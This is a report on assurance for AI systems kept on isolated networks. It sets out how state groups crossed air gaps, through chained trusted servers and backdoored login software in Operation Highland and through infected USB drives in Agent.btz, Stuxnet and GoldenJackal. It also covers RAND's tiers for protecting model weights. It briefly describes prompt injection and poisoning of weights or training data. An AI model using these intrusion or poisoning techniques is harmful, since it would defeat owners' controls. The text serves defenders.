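# State-sponsored intrusions into isolated networks: what security assurance for AI systems and critical infrastructure should cover

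## What an air gap is and why AI systems are kept behind one

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and outside networks. Data crosses only when a person carries it, usually on a disc or memory stick, so an attacker in another country has no network connection through which to break in or take data out. Armed forces keep their most sensitive computers this way. So do stock exchanges, insurers and biomedical manufacturers, according to Israeli researchers cited in Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

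Owners of sensitive AI systems want the same protection. A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. But many networks called "air-gapped" have some link to the outside, so "isolated network" is the safer term for any network that its owner treats as cut off, whether or not a true air gap exists. State-sponsored groups, meaning intrusion teams that investigators judge to be run or backed by a government, have repeatedly entered such networks, as in Operation Highland. Anyone who claims that an isolated AI system is secure therefore has to prove it, starting by stating what kind of isolation the system has.

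### Degrees of isolation

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the strictest and oldest meaning of an air gap, in which two systems have no physical connection and data moves between them only when a person transfers it. Shirey's example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with somebody carrying a disk from one to the other. Because the definition includes manual transfer, even a perfect air gap has a boundary crossing, which is any route by which data, commands, equipment or people pass between an isolated network and the outside.

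Shirey's wording leaves unclear whether a radio link counts as a connection. In October 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the companies that issue website certificates, debated adding the words "or wirelessly" to the definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that he would expect a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation. His test is arguably more useful to a defender because it concerns what an attacker would have to do, while the older wording only lists the kinds of link that must be missing.

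A looser arrangement uses a data diode, a device that permits a connection in one direction only. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for the device. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry is more exact. It describes a combination of hardware that is physically unable to send anything back and software that copies databases and imitates servers. The software is there because ordinary network programs need replies. A sending program waits for an acknowledgement, which cannot come back through the diode, so software on the sending side supplies one. Software on the receiving side rebuilds the database for people there to consult.

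SERDP-ESTCP, two environmental research programmes at the US Defense Department, ran a project to demonstrate that a low-cost diode provides "the security of an air gap" between networks. A diode can provide that security in one direction at most. If it only lets data out, from a plant to its head office, it stops outsiders from sending commands in but does not stop secrets from leaving. Reversing the diode keeps the secrets in but allows malicious files to enter.

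The loosest form of isolation is a segregated network with no direct internet route. It has ordinary two-way connections, usually to an office network, through a firewall (a device that passes or blocks traffic according to rules). The security industry uses the term "air gap" broadly. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* lists three types and calls the physical one the gold standard, and TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical separation" by encryption and by rules about who can access what. Such measures can be sensible, but the office network has its own internet connection, and an attacker who takes over an office machine can try any route the firewall permits.

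This may well be the usual case in industry. Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity to OT* describes self-contained, air-gapped plant networks as no longer realistic, because companies have connected their systems to improve productivity.

How much assurance an air-gap claim provides depends on how isolated the network is. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, told a conference, "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that." NDTV's *What Shields India's Military Against Honey Traps?* describes the networks as physically isolated from the public internet, a weaker condition than having no outside connection. Hindustan Times points out that Dixit did not explain how India seals them. Even if the gap is complete, his conclusion covers only attackers who need a connection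 from outside, and he immediately added that insiders were the remaining threat.

### The AI that isolated networks hold

Industrial plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and cooling systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes how AI enters these systems. It uses the Purdue Model, a common way to divide a plant's computers into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5.

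Models near the machinery are small and predictive. A controller at level 1 may run a lightweight model that detects local anomalies or balances loads. At level 2, models read data from the supervisory system and alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble. Models at level 3 use the plant's stored history to predict when a machine will need maintenance, and may recommend actions to the people on shift. Large language models mostly run on the business network and use data exported from the plant.

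The data behind these models needs protection too. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and records of safety arrangements stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and temperature readings soon lose their value, but CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer. A stolen maintenance model could therefore reveal something about how the plant behaves.

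AI can also make a network harder to isolate, because some operational technology (OT) devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise operators to ask vendors whether the product can run on site without one. If the model has to run elsewhere, they recommend that the plant push data out to it, so that the AI system has no persistent access to the plant's network.

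Military and intelligence users isolate AI systems because much of their material is classified and cannot go to a commercial service, so they run the model where the material is held. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI, It Needs to Prove It Can Assure* lists analysis, cyber defence, logistics, language processing and mission planning among the national-security tasks that already use AI. In ExecutiveBiz's *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments*, Gilman describes intelligence teams that run language-processing models directly on classified datasets inside air-gapped networks. His description is plausible, but he sells to this market as the manager of the US military's account at Cloudera, a data-software company.

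A research laboratory may hold confidential data, expensive computing hardware and models it built itself. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend air-gapped AI for laboratories, defence and critical infrastructure, largely because they distrust cloud services. A company that runs a model for its customers can see every query they send, and Samsung's proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT. Isolation deals with that problem because queries no longer go to a cloud company.

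They also list prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions, among the risks of cloud models. Isolation helps less against this risk, because a document containing such instructions works just as well when someone carries it in by hand. Isolation may only make it harder for the attacker to collect the result.

If a laboratory trains its own model, a foreign government is likely to want the model's weights most. The research institute RAND grades the protection of AI models from SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A draft standard for SL5 now exists.

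### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. An intruder who copies a model's weights violates it, and the theft can go unnoticed because the original file stays in place. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. An intruder who changes a few of the weights, or some of the training data, might leave a system that answers normally except in the cases that matter to the intruder. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

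The three settings rank confidentiality, integrity and availability differently. A water company puts availability and integrity first, because losing its pumps would do far more harm than the publication of last week's pump readings. An intelligence agency may prefer a system that stops working to one that leaks. A data diode that only lets data out may therefore suit the water company well but be nearly useless for protecting an AI laboratory's model weights. Plants also have to consider safety, which CISA and its partners treat as separate from security and limit to physical harm to people and property.

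### A control and the evidence that it works

A control is a measure put in place to protect one of these properties, such as a locked room, a diode, or a rule against bringing in phones. Having a control does not guarantee that it works. A laboratory may have an excellent diode and also a forgotten cable that bypasses it. The purchase order for the diode is evidence only that the laboratory bought it. Evidence that the control works would be a dated record of a search for such cables, including the method, the rooms covered and the findings.

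Evidence cannot measure exactly how secure a system is, however much of it there is. Shirey defines an assurance level as a rank for how confident someone can be that a system meets its stated requirements, and he quotes a NIST caution that it is often virtually impossible to know exactly how secure a system is. An owner can instead produce an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system meets a stated security claim against a stated attacker. The Cipher Brief similarly describes assurance as proving, among other things, that an AI capability is secure enough for its environment.

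In a commentary for Federal News Network, Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security company Fortanix, argues that an air gap protects the perimeter but does not stop an administrator who logs in at a console inside it from reading what a model is processing in memory. He also contrasts attestation with the documents and periodic audits that organisations usually use to demonstrate their controls. In attestation, the hardware reports which firmware and software a machine is running and signs the report with a key embedded in the chip, so that software alone cannot forge it.

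Kashyap has a commercial interest in hardware-based security, but he is probably right that a signed report is better evidence of what was running at a given moment than a policy document. The report does not show that the software was free of flaws, because an attested machine can run a vulnerable program and still produce a valid signature.

### What isolation costs the defender

Most modern software is built to run with a network connection. FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes US federal computing as based for years on the assumption that connectivity is reliable and computing can be centralised. An isolated network can rely on neither, and its defenders lose some of their usual tools.

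The best-known drawback of isolation is slower patching. An office computer downloads a security fix within hours of its release, but on an isolated network an administrator has to download the fix elsewhere, carry it in and install it by hand. TechTarget warns that the software falls out of date when administrators grow lax about this. An intruder who gets in can then exploit flaws that have already been fixed elsewhere.

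AI systems take more work to deploy behind an air gap because they depend on many separate components. DZone's developer guide *Deploying AI Models in Air Gapped Environments* recommends gathering every software package, weight file and configuration before installation, and rehearsing on a machine set up with the same isolation. Even then, something may break because a program tries to send usage data to its maker or check its licence online.

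Threat data also reaches an air-gapped network late. Security companies continually circulate file fingerprints and network addresses found in other victims' systems, and a connected monitoring tool receives them as they appear. A tool behind an air gap compares current activity with the list that came in on the last disc.

Isolation also complicates attestation. To check a signed hardware report, a verifier needs the manufacturer's certificates and an up-to-date list of those that have been revoked. A connected organisation can get both from the manufacturer's online service, but an isolated one has to import copies and run its own verifier. Until the next import, it may keep trusting a machine whose certificate the manufacturer has already revoked.

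Isolation also slows the clean-up after an intrusion. A company with a connection can wipe its machines and download fresh software from the makers, but an isolated site has to rebuild from stored copies and be sure that the intruder never touched them. The site can reduce all these delays by carrying material in more often, but every delivery is another chance for something malicious to come in with the patches.

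### A fictional laboratory

A hypothetical research laboratory, with invented figures, illustrates these trade-offs. Its isolated cluster, a group of linked computers that work as one, holds a trained model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte. The model therefore takes up 1 terabyte, so the laboratory's most valuable possession would fit on a single portable drive.

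Software updates arrive once a month. If fixes appear evenly through a 30-day month, they wait an average of 15 days and at most 30 for the next delivery, and examining them adds to the delay. When something fails, a maintenance engineer from the hardware supplier visits with a laptop and spare parts. A monitoring feed sends temperatures, workloads and fault reports to head office so that staff can check the cluster's health. The cooling plant has a small AI model that adjusts pumps and fans to save electricity. The cluster has to stop if the cooling does, so an attacker could shut it down through the cooling plant without touching the weights.

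The cluster that the director calls air-gapped does not meet Shirey's definition, because its monitoring feed sends data out automatically, with no person carrying it. The cluster has a one-way connection if the feed's cable runs through a diode, but is only a segregated network if it runs through a firewall.

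## How state groups have entered isolated networks

In Operation Highland, which became public in June 2026, intruders reached an isolated network through servers that could already connect to it. In most other published cases, the intruders had no network connection to exploit, so they put malicious software (malware) on removable drives that people carried to the isolated networks. A network can resist one route and be vulnerable to the other, so anyone who assesses an isolated AI system has to consider both.

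### Operation Highland

Sygnia, a company that investigates intrusions for the victims, published its findings on 8 June 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*. Sygnia calls the intruders Velvet Ant and describes them as "China-nexus", an industry term for attackers with apparent ties to China. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* notes that Sygnia has not disclosed the victim's name or industry.

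The group started on the organisation's internet-facing servers. It installed a modified copy of a public networking tool there for remote control, and a second program to relay its traffic to internal machines. The intruders disguised both programs as ordinary system processes and set them to restart whenever the machine did (Mitchell, 2026, *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*). Persistence is the specialist term for an intruder's means of keeping access after restarts, password changes and partial clean-up.

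Velvet Ant then built a chain of servers leading inward. A web server often passes a visitor's request to another server deeper in the organisation, which processes it and returns an answer. Velvet Ant changed the settings on both servers. When the group sent a specially addressed request to the outer server, the inner one started a hidden program, which logged in to a machine on the isolated network and ran a script there. Each step used a connection the organisation already trusted, so an observer would have had little reason to suspect it.

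On the isolated network, the intruders altered the software that controls logins. The servers ran Linux, where a component called PAM checks passwords and a set of programs called OpenSSH lets administrators work on a machine remotely. They replaced parts of both with versions that still worked normally for legitimate users. Some of the altered PAM modules accepted a secret password, and others also recorded the name and password of every legitimate user who logged in. The altered OpenSSH programs recorded passwords and the commands that administrators typed, and stored them in encrypted files.

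According to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*, a hidden switch let the intruders turn this recording off for their own sessions. They also added their own keys to the servers' lists of approved keys, so they could log in without a password.

An administrator who changed a password because they suspected it had been stolen would have typed the new one into the intruders' software. The Hacker News (2026) therefore advises defenders to remove the altered software before resetting any passwords. This is difficult because a faulty replacement can lock the administrators out.

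Sygnia found nine malicious versions of a single PAM module, each built in a separate software environment. Its analysts took this as a sign of a well-resourced operation, because someone had to produce and maintain all nine. Muncaster (2026) writes in *AI Autopsy* that the group replaced nine modules, but this seems to be a misreading.

Sygnia got its date of 2016 from a set of altered OpenSSH programs older than the nine versions. These programs saved what users typed in files named after the time of each login, and the oldest names are from 2016. That date is probably right for the first known activity. File dates are weak evidence in general, and Clubic describes how this group forged the dates on some of its files to make them blend in, but the group had nothing obvious to gain by giving its own records false early dates.

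It is less certain that the group was there the whole time. Chen Tiktin, who leads Sygnia's incident response team, wrote of "a near-decade of undetected presence". That is a reasonable reading of traces that old, but the group could also have left for a year or two and come back.

Sygnia is the only source for nearly all of this, and nobody outside the company and its client can check the findings against the machines. Help Net Security notes that Sygnia does not say how the group first got into the internet-facing servers. MITRE's *Velvet Ant* (2025), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of intrusion groups, offers little independent support because its two named contributors work for Sygnia. The entry dates the group's activity from at least 2021, although MITRE last revised it in July 2026, after the Highland report came out.

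These are reasons to treat the dates and the attribution with some care. They matter less for the method, because a defender can check an isolated server for altered login software without relying on Sygnia's attribution.

Some reposts also confuse Highland with two earlier Velvet Ant cases. Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group 'Velvet Ant' Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence* describes a late-2023 investigation at a large organisation where the group had kept access for at least three years. The group had hidden in F5 load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers. Sygnia reported later, in 2024, that the group had also exploited a flaw in Cisco network switches.

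ThreatCluster's *Operation Highland* lists the Cisco flaw as part of Highland. The Hacker News treats the two as separate cases and explains that an attacker needs administrator access to a switch to exploit the flaw. The flaw could help an intruder stay in a network but could not have let one in. An owner who read ThreatCluster's account might patch a few switches and think the problem was solved, even though none of the steps Sygnia describes in Highland depended on those switches.

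### Whether Highland's network was air-gapped

The network was not air-gapped by Shirey's definition, though Muncaster and Clubic both call it that. A server on the office side could log in to machines on the isolated side without anyone carrying data between them. *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade* quotes Sygnia's claim that the group got in with "no direct connection to the critical infrastructure network ever required", but an indirect connection clearly existed. Mitchell writes that most systems in the segment had no internet access, so a few may have had it.

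Someone with a true air gap could therefore object that Highland does not apply to them, and as far as the definition goes, they would be right. Highland is not evidence that anyone can cross a true air gap over a network, and it would be wrong to cite it as such in an assurance case.

Journalists who covered the case did not report whether the owner believed the network was isolated. It could plausibly have held that belief and been wrong. Sygnia warns that in segmented networks "the assumption of isolation can create a false sense of security", but that is general advice. The owner may instead have known about the login route, perhaps because its own administrators needed it, and judged it safe.

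Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told Muncaster that the relevant question is whether an attacker could eventually reach the system. He thinks defenders rely too much on architectural diagrams and intended controls, while attackers look for whatever they can actually reach.

Networks with some two-way connection are probably the most common kind in industry, so Highland is relevant to most owners who call their networks "air-gapped". An owner can dismiss the case only after showing that no such connection exists. A network diagram is poor evidence of that, because the people who drew it may not have known about every connection.

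### Entry by removable drive

A true air gap blocks the Highland route, but people still carry data across it, and attackers have used that since at least 2008.

The attacker usually starts by infecting an internet-connected computer that belongs to someone who also works on the isolated network. When that person plugs in a USB drive, the malware copies itself onto it. The person, who may notice nothing, then takes the drive to an isolated machine, where the malware runs, gathers files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is back in the first computer, the malware there sends the files to the attacker and can collect new instructions for the next trip.

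In *Jumping the air gap*, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022) of the Slovak security company ESET call this kind of malware a framework. To qualify, it must set up an offline, covert means of communication between an air-gapped system and the attacker. Frameworks can be connected or offline. A connected framework relies on an infected computer with internet access. An offline framework has no such computer, so the attacker needs someone on site to bring the drive and probably to collect it again.

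Agent.btz, the earliest of the well-known cases, reached classified US military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* two years later that somebody had put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the program had spread through both unclassified and classified systems. He wrote that data could have gone from there to servers under foreign control, but did not say outright that any had. According to *The Washington Post*, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found the program after noticing it trying to send signals out of the classified network.

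Stuxnet, by contrast, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz by interfering with the controllers that set their speed. The plant had no internet connection, and the program probably came in on contractors' drives or laptops. A small security company in Belarus identified it in June 2010, after a customer in Iran asked for help with machines that kept restarting. By then it had been spreading for about a year, and perhaps much longer in an earlier version, and had infected many computers that had nothing to do with Natanz.

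More recently, ESET researchers reported on the company's research site, WeLiveSecurity, that the espionage group GoldenJackal had attacked a European government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024 with tools capable of reaching air-gapped systems. While analysing those tools, they identified an earlier attack on air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. Version 2 (2024), a distributor of security products, reports that ESET dated the embassy attack to August and September 2019, and again to July 2021.

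The group used different tools at the embassy and at the government organisation. ESET found it unusual for any group to deploy two toolsets for isolated networks within five years, because they are hard to build. ESET had not seen the embassy's tools anywhere else. A defender who searched for the embassy's tools in 2022 would probably have missed the new ones, even with an up-to-date list of malware fingerprints.

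ESET reviewed all the known malware frameworks in 2021. SecurityWeek reports that it counted 17 over 15 years, and that all of them used USB drives and ran only on Windows. ESET counted only malware that created an offline channel to the attacker, and a USB drive is the obvious way to do that, so the count doesn't show that attackers nearly always get into isolated networks by USB drive. Highland would not have been counted, because its intruders used ordinary network connections.

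The review does establish that many different groups have used removable drives over a long period, so controls on drives address a well-documented threat.

In ESET's press release, Alexis Dorais-Joncas, one of the researchers behind the review, says that an air gap gives extra protection but does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems and poor employee habits. The press release also recommends up-to-date security software on individual machines. ESET sells such software, but the advice is reasonable because software on isolated machines tends to become outdated, and some frameworks used flaws in Windows to run as soon as someone opened the drive.

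### The cases side by side

For most of these cases, the published dates give only a rough estimate of dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery.

| Case | Crossing used | Purpose | Dwell time | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz | USB drive | Espionage | Not established | Signals from inside a classified network |
| Stuxnet | Drives or laptops, probably through contractors | Sabotage | About a year or longer | A customer elsewhere reported restarting computers |
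| GoldenJackal at the embassy | USB drive | Espionage | Not established; activity in 2019 and 2021 | ESET's detections, later matched to the group |
| GoldenJackal at the government organisation | USB drive | Espionage | Repeated attacks over 22 months | ESET's detections |
| Highland | Chain of trusted servers | Espionage | Up to about ten years | Not reported |

Whether an attacker needs a way out of an isolated network as well as a way in depends on the attack's purpose. Stuxnet only needed a way in, because its makers had built into the program the instructions it needed to do its damage. A spy also has to get information out, which gives the defender another chance to notice. A laboratory that searches everything coming in but lets drives leave unexamined has made sabotage harder, but has not made it harder to carry stolen data out.

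A drive is also slow. In the fictional laboratory, updates arrive once a month, so even if the same drive goes back each time to an infected office computer, a spy could send instructions and collect results at most 12 times a year. In the real Highland case, Velvet Ant could send a web request and have a script run on the isolated network almost at once. An intruder who wants to explore an unfamiliar network for years would surely prefer a chain of servers if one is available.

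Highland's dwell time was about 30 times the median for espionage intrusions, according to Centrum.cz, which takes the median of 122 days from *M-Trends 2026*, a report by the security company Mandiant. The network's isolation may have helped the intruders. Defenders tend to watch a network less closely when they think nobody can reach it, and Sygnia found Velvet Ant in components that behave normally and produce no suspicious log entries.

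In every case where the means of discovery is known, something other than the air gap exposed the intrusion. NSA analysts happened to notice outgoing signals, Stuxnet's makers let it spread too far, and ESET already had detection software in the right places. ESET's detections may well have come from connected machines, because security software on a properly isolated computer cannot report to its maker.

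### How firm the attributions are

Tying an intrusion to a government takes two steps. Investigators first match the malware to a known group, and then they or someone else connect the group to a state. The evidence for one step can be much stronger than the evidence for the other.

Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* lists several frameworks that researchers had attributed to specific groups with high confidence, including Retro and Ramsay (DarkHotel), USBStealer (Sednit) and USBFerry (Tropic Trooper). The US and British governments have publicly identified Sednit as a unit of Russian military intelligence, so USBStealer's links to Sednit and to the Russian state are both fairly solid. Researchers tend to place DarkHotel in South Korea and Tropic Trooper in China, but with less public evidence. Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz list separately the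 frameworks whose attribution they call controversial.

ESET's report also states that all the frameworks were built for espionage. Stuxnet is an exception among attacks on isolated networks, since its main purpose was to break machines.

*The New York Times* reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had made Stuxnet. Neither government has officially confirmed this, though most specialists accept it. Lynn attributed Agent.btz to a foreign intelligence agency without naming the country, and press reports linked it to Russia.

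GoldenJackal's sponsor is more doubtful. The researchers tied the attacks to the group through its choice of victims and similarities in the code and functions of its tools. This is decent evidence that the group was responsible, but they named no state. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* mentions small overlaps with Turla, a group linked to Russia, but these can also come from copied or shared tools. Calling GoldenJackal state-sponsored is an inference from its diplomatic targets and the effort it put in.

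The evidence of state involvement in Highland is weaker than for Stuxnet but stronger than for GoldenJackal. Sygnia has followed Velvet Ant through several investigations, but no government or second company has published evidence confirming the link to China. The use of altered versions of OpenSSH doesn't confirm it either. Xavier Mertens, an instructor at the training organisation SANS Institute, told Muncaster that criminals who hijack Linux machines to mine cryptocurrency have long used them too.

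The nine separate builds and the years of patience are better evidence of state involvement. Separate builds may be weaker evidence in future intrusions, though. Rob Hughes, RSA's security chief, thinks AI can shorten such work and lower the skill it requires.

### The November 2026 breach of US intelligence agencies

Lists of intrusions leave out the isolated networks that intruders failed to enter, so they can make isolation look weaker than it is. Isolation may have worked during a breach in November 2026.

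Hackers got into a system that US intelligence agencies use to analyse public and commercial material, such as satellite images and social media. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, names the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as affected. Unnamed people told the reporters that the breach exposed some unclassified information but did not put classified material at risk.

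*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source who said the same of the classified networks. One of two people who spoke to DiMolfetta for *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026) also said this.

This account fits how the systems differ. Analysts who collect public material need access to outside websites. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that such networks are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet. WSOC-TV (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that classified systems are generally not connected to it. The hackers had a way into the open system but apparently none into the classified ones, which is what isolation should achieve.

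An ODNI official told CNN that there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems", but disruption is a poor test of whether an intruder is in a network. Spies normally avoid disrupting anything, and Highland's intruders collected passwords for years while the servers kept working. Disruptions also have other causes. The NSA's internal classified network had failed for days during the previous week, and officials said that a cyberattack was not the cause.

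The stronger claim, that the hackers never got into classified networks, came only from anonymous sources, who made it soon after the agencies discovered the breach. It may well be true, but nobody has reported that the hackers tried to reach those networks, and if they did not try, the breach did not test the isolation. IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* notes that the early reports did not explain how the hackers got in or establish whether they had viewed, copied or removed any data.

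Investigators have not identified the culprit. Two people told the *Times* that early signs suggested China was responsible. One sign they cited was the use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. The use of Artex is weak evidence, because the tool has been publicly available since July and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world.

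Even if the classified networks were untouched, the agencies may have lost valuable information. Bernstein argues that an adversary who can see what analysts search for learns about US intelligence priorities and blind spots without opening a classified file. An AI laboratory could have the same problem if its researchers use connected computers to look up the methods they are trying on the isolated cluster.

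### Why known cases give no success rate

A laboratory would benefit from knowing how often attacks on isolated networks succeed, but the public record includes neither the number of attempts nor the number of successful entries.

Successful entries go uncounted when nobody discovers them or when the victim keeps the discovery quiet. Failed attempts are even harder to count. A guard who confiscates a memory stick may never learn what was on it, and nobody reports an infected drive that stays in a drawer.

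The publicly known intrusions into isolated networks are not enough to work out how often such attacks succeed. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts and succeed 20 times, and that half of the successes become public. The public then knows of 10 intrusions, and the success rate is 2 per cent. If the attackers instead make 400 attempts and succeed 200 times, but only one success in 20 becomes public, the public still knows of 10 intrusions, although the success rate is 50 per cent.

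The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample of successful intrusions. Investigators are more likely to find malware that goes wrong, as Stuxnet did when it spread so widely, and malware in places where they already have software running.

ESET discovered and analysed three of the 17 frameworks itself, according to NorthSec's *Jumping the air gap*, the summary of a talk on the ESET review. All 17 ran on Windows, perhaps partly because companies like ESET have many customers on Windows. IT Brief New Zealand's *ESET analyses malicious frameworks targeting physically isolated networks* (2021) describes the 17 as all those known to date, but Highland had probably been under way on Linux servers for about five years by then.

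The same problem affects trends. Cybersecurity Help reports that researchers detected four of the 17 frameworks in the first half of 2020 alone, and SecurityWeek takes this as proof of increased interest among attackers. That may be right, but researchers may also have become better at looking, or learned from one discovery what to search for next. GoldenJackal's embassy attack began in 2019, but ESET did not publish its findings until 2024, so any earlier count of 2019 attacks would have missed it.

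Dwell times are biased too, probably downwards. Mandiant's median of 122 days includes only intrusions that someone has found, so it leaves out an intruder who got in 12 years ago and is still undetected.

The ESET count of 17 frameworks in 15 years, about one a year across a great many isolated networks, does not show that the risk to the laboratory is low, because a framework is a set of tools that a group can use against any number of victims. The count also leaves out every intrusion through a chain of servers. The laboratory's director can learn from the known cases which routes attackers have used, and the assurance case has to address those routes, but the director cannot use the cases to estimate the probability that an attack on the laboratory would fail.

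## Deciding which attackers and which assets to cover

An owner can decide which attackers a system must withstand, and what it must keep from them, even without knowing how likely an attack is to succeed. Both decisions come before choosing controls, because a control that works against one attacker may not work against another. Blocking a USB port is decent protection against a careless employee but does very little against a state that can bribe the administrator.

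### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) developed its SL1 to SL5 scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* by working backwards from the attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could bring someone closer to stealing a model's weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribery and a military takeover of the building, and include digital access to air-gapped networks. RAND kept a technique if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that never became public.

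The researchers then sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each capacity includes everything that weaker attackers can do. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the capacity with the same number. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

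| Capacity | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
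| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Besides its budget, an OC5 operation has people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and they can use access that their government has built up over decades. RAND limits the OC5 category to the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. By contrast, a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

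RAND's wording is more cautious at the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Anyone who promises that a system is safe from the most capable states is therefore claiming more than RAND does.

Insiders belong to OC3. They have little money, but a senior researcher may already have access to the weights. Since the capacities are cumulative, an owner who chooses OC4 must also defend against insiders. SL2 does not cover them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

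### How far to trust the ratings

To decide which controls belong at which level, RAND's experts rated how feasible each vector is for attackers of each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A control against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only owners worried about states need controls against those vectors.

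The rating is a rough estimate of how likely one operation using the vector is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. It does not measure the chance of getting into a well-defended laboratory or account for repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10).

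RAND collected the ratings in rounds. The experts gave first estimates, commented on draft scores and finally discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An uncontested score may therefore mean that everyone agreed, or that few people knew enough to object. RAND disregarded opinions that contradicted documented attacks, which seems sensible.

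The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 attackers, and about physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and the group of vectors that includes access to air-gapped networks. These are the ratings that the owner of an isolated AI system needs most.

RAND gives several reasons to think its ratings are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also warns against judging security by the price of an attack, because a state that has already paid to develop a way into a common web browser can use it again for far less.

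For the later report, 20 experts gave each vector a yes or a no, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A middling score could mean that the experts were split rather than that the attack is moderately difficult. The researchers held their workshop in May 2025, so both sets of ratings are older than the AI-assisted intrusions of the past year.

A high rating for OC4 is a good reason to include a control, but a rating of 1 is a weak reason to leave one out, especially for the vectors the experts knew least about.

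### What a state would want

Weights are the obvious target for a thief, who can use them immediately and pay only to run the model, not to train it. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a US cent for running such a model on a thousand tokens (pieces of words).

Research insights are the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only a single model. However, to use the method, the thief needs computers, data and engineers, all of which a large state is likely to have.

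An isolated cluster protects insights poorly because the researchers who know them can disclose them elsewhere. Some important methods are short enough to explain in a conversation. The experts in the later study considered the most serious threat to insights to be human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, seduction or a friendly chat at a conference. An owner can reasonably decide to protect weights at SL4 and insights at a lower level, provided the owner states this in the assurance case.

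RAND's first report excludes training data, partly because companies often scrape it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others. That reasoning does not apply to an armed force with classified data or a hospital laboratory with patient records. A foreign state may want to read such data, or to alter it so that the next model trained on it learns something false.

Outsiders can also copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Google Cloud reports that these "distillation attacks" have increased as a way to steal intellectual property. They are harder to carry out against an isolated model, which has few users, but in an intelligence agency the answers themselves may be the secret that needs protecting.

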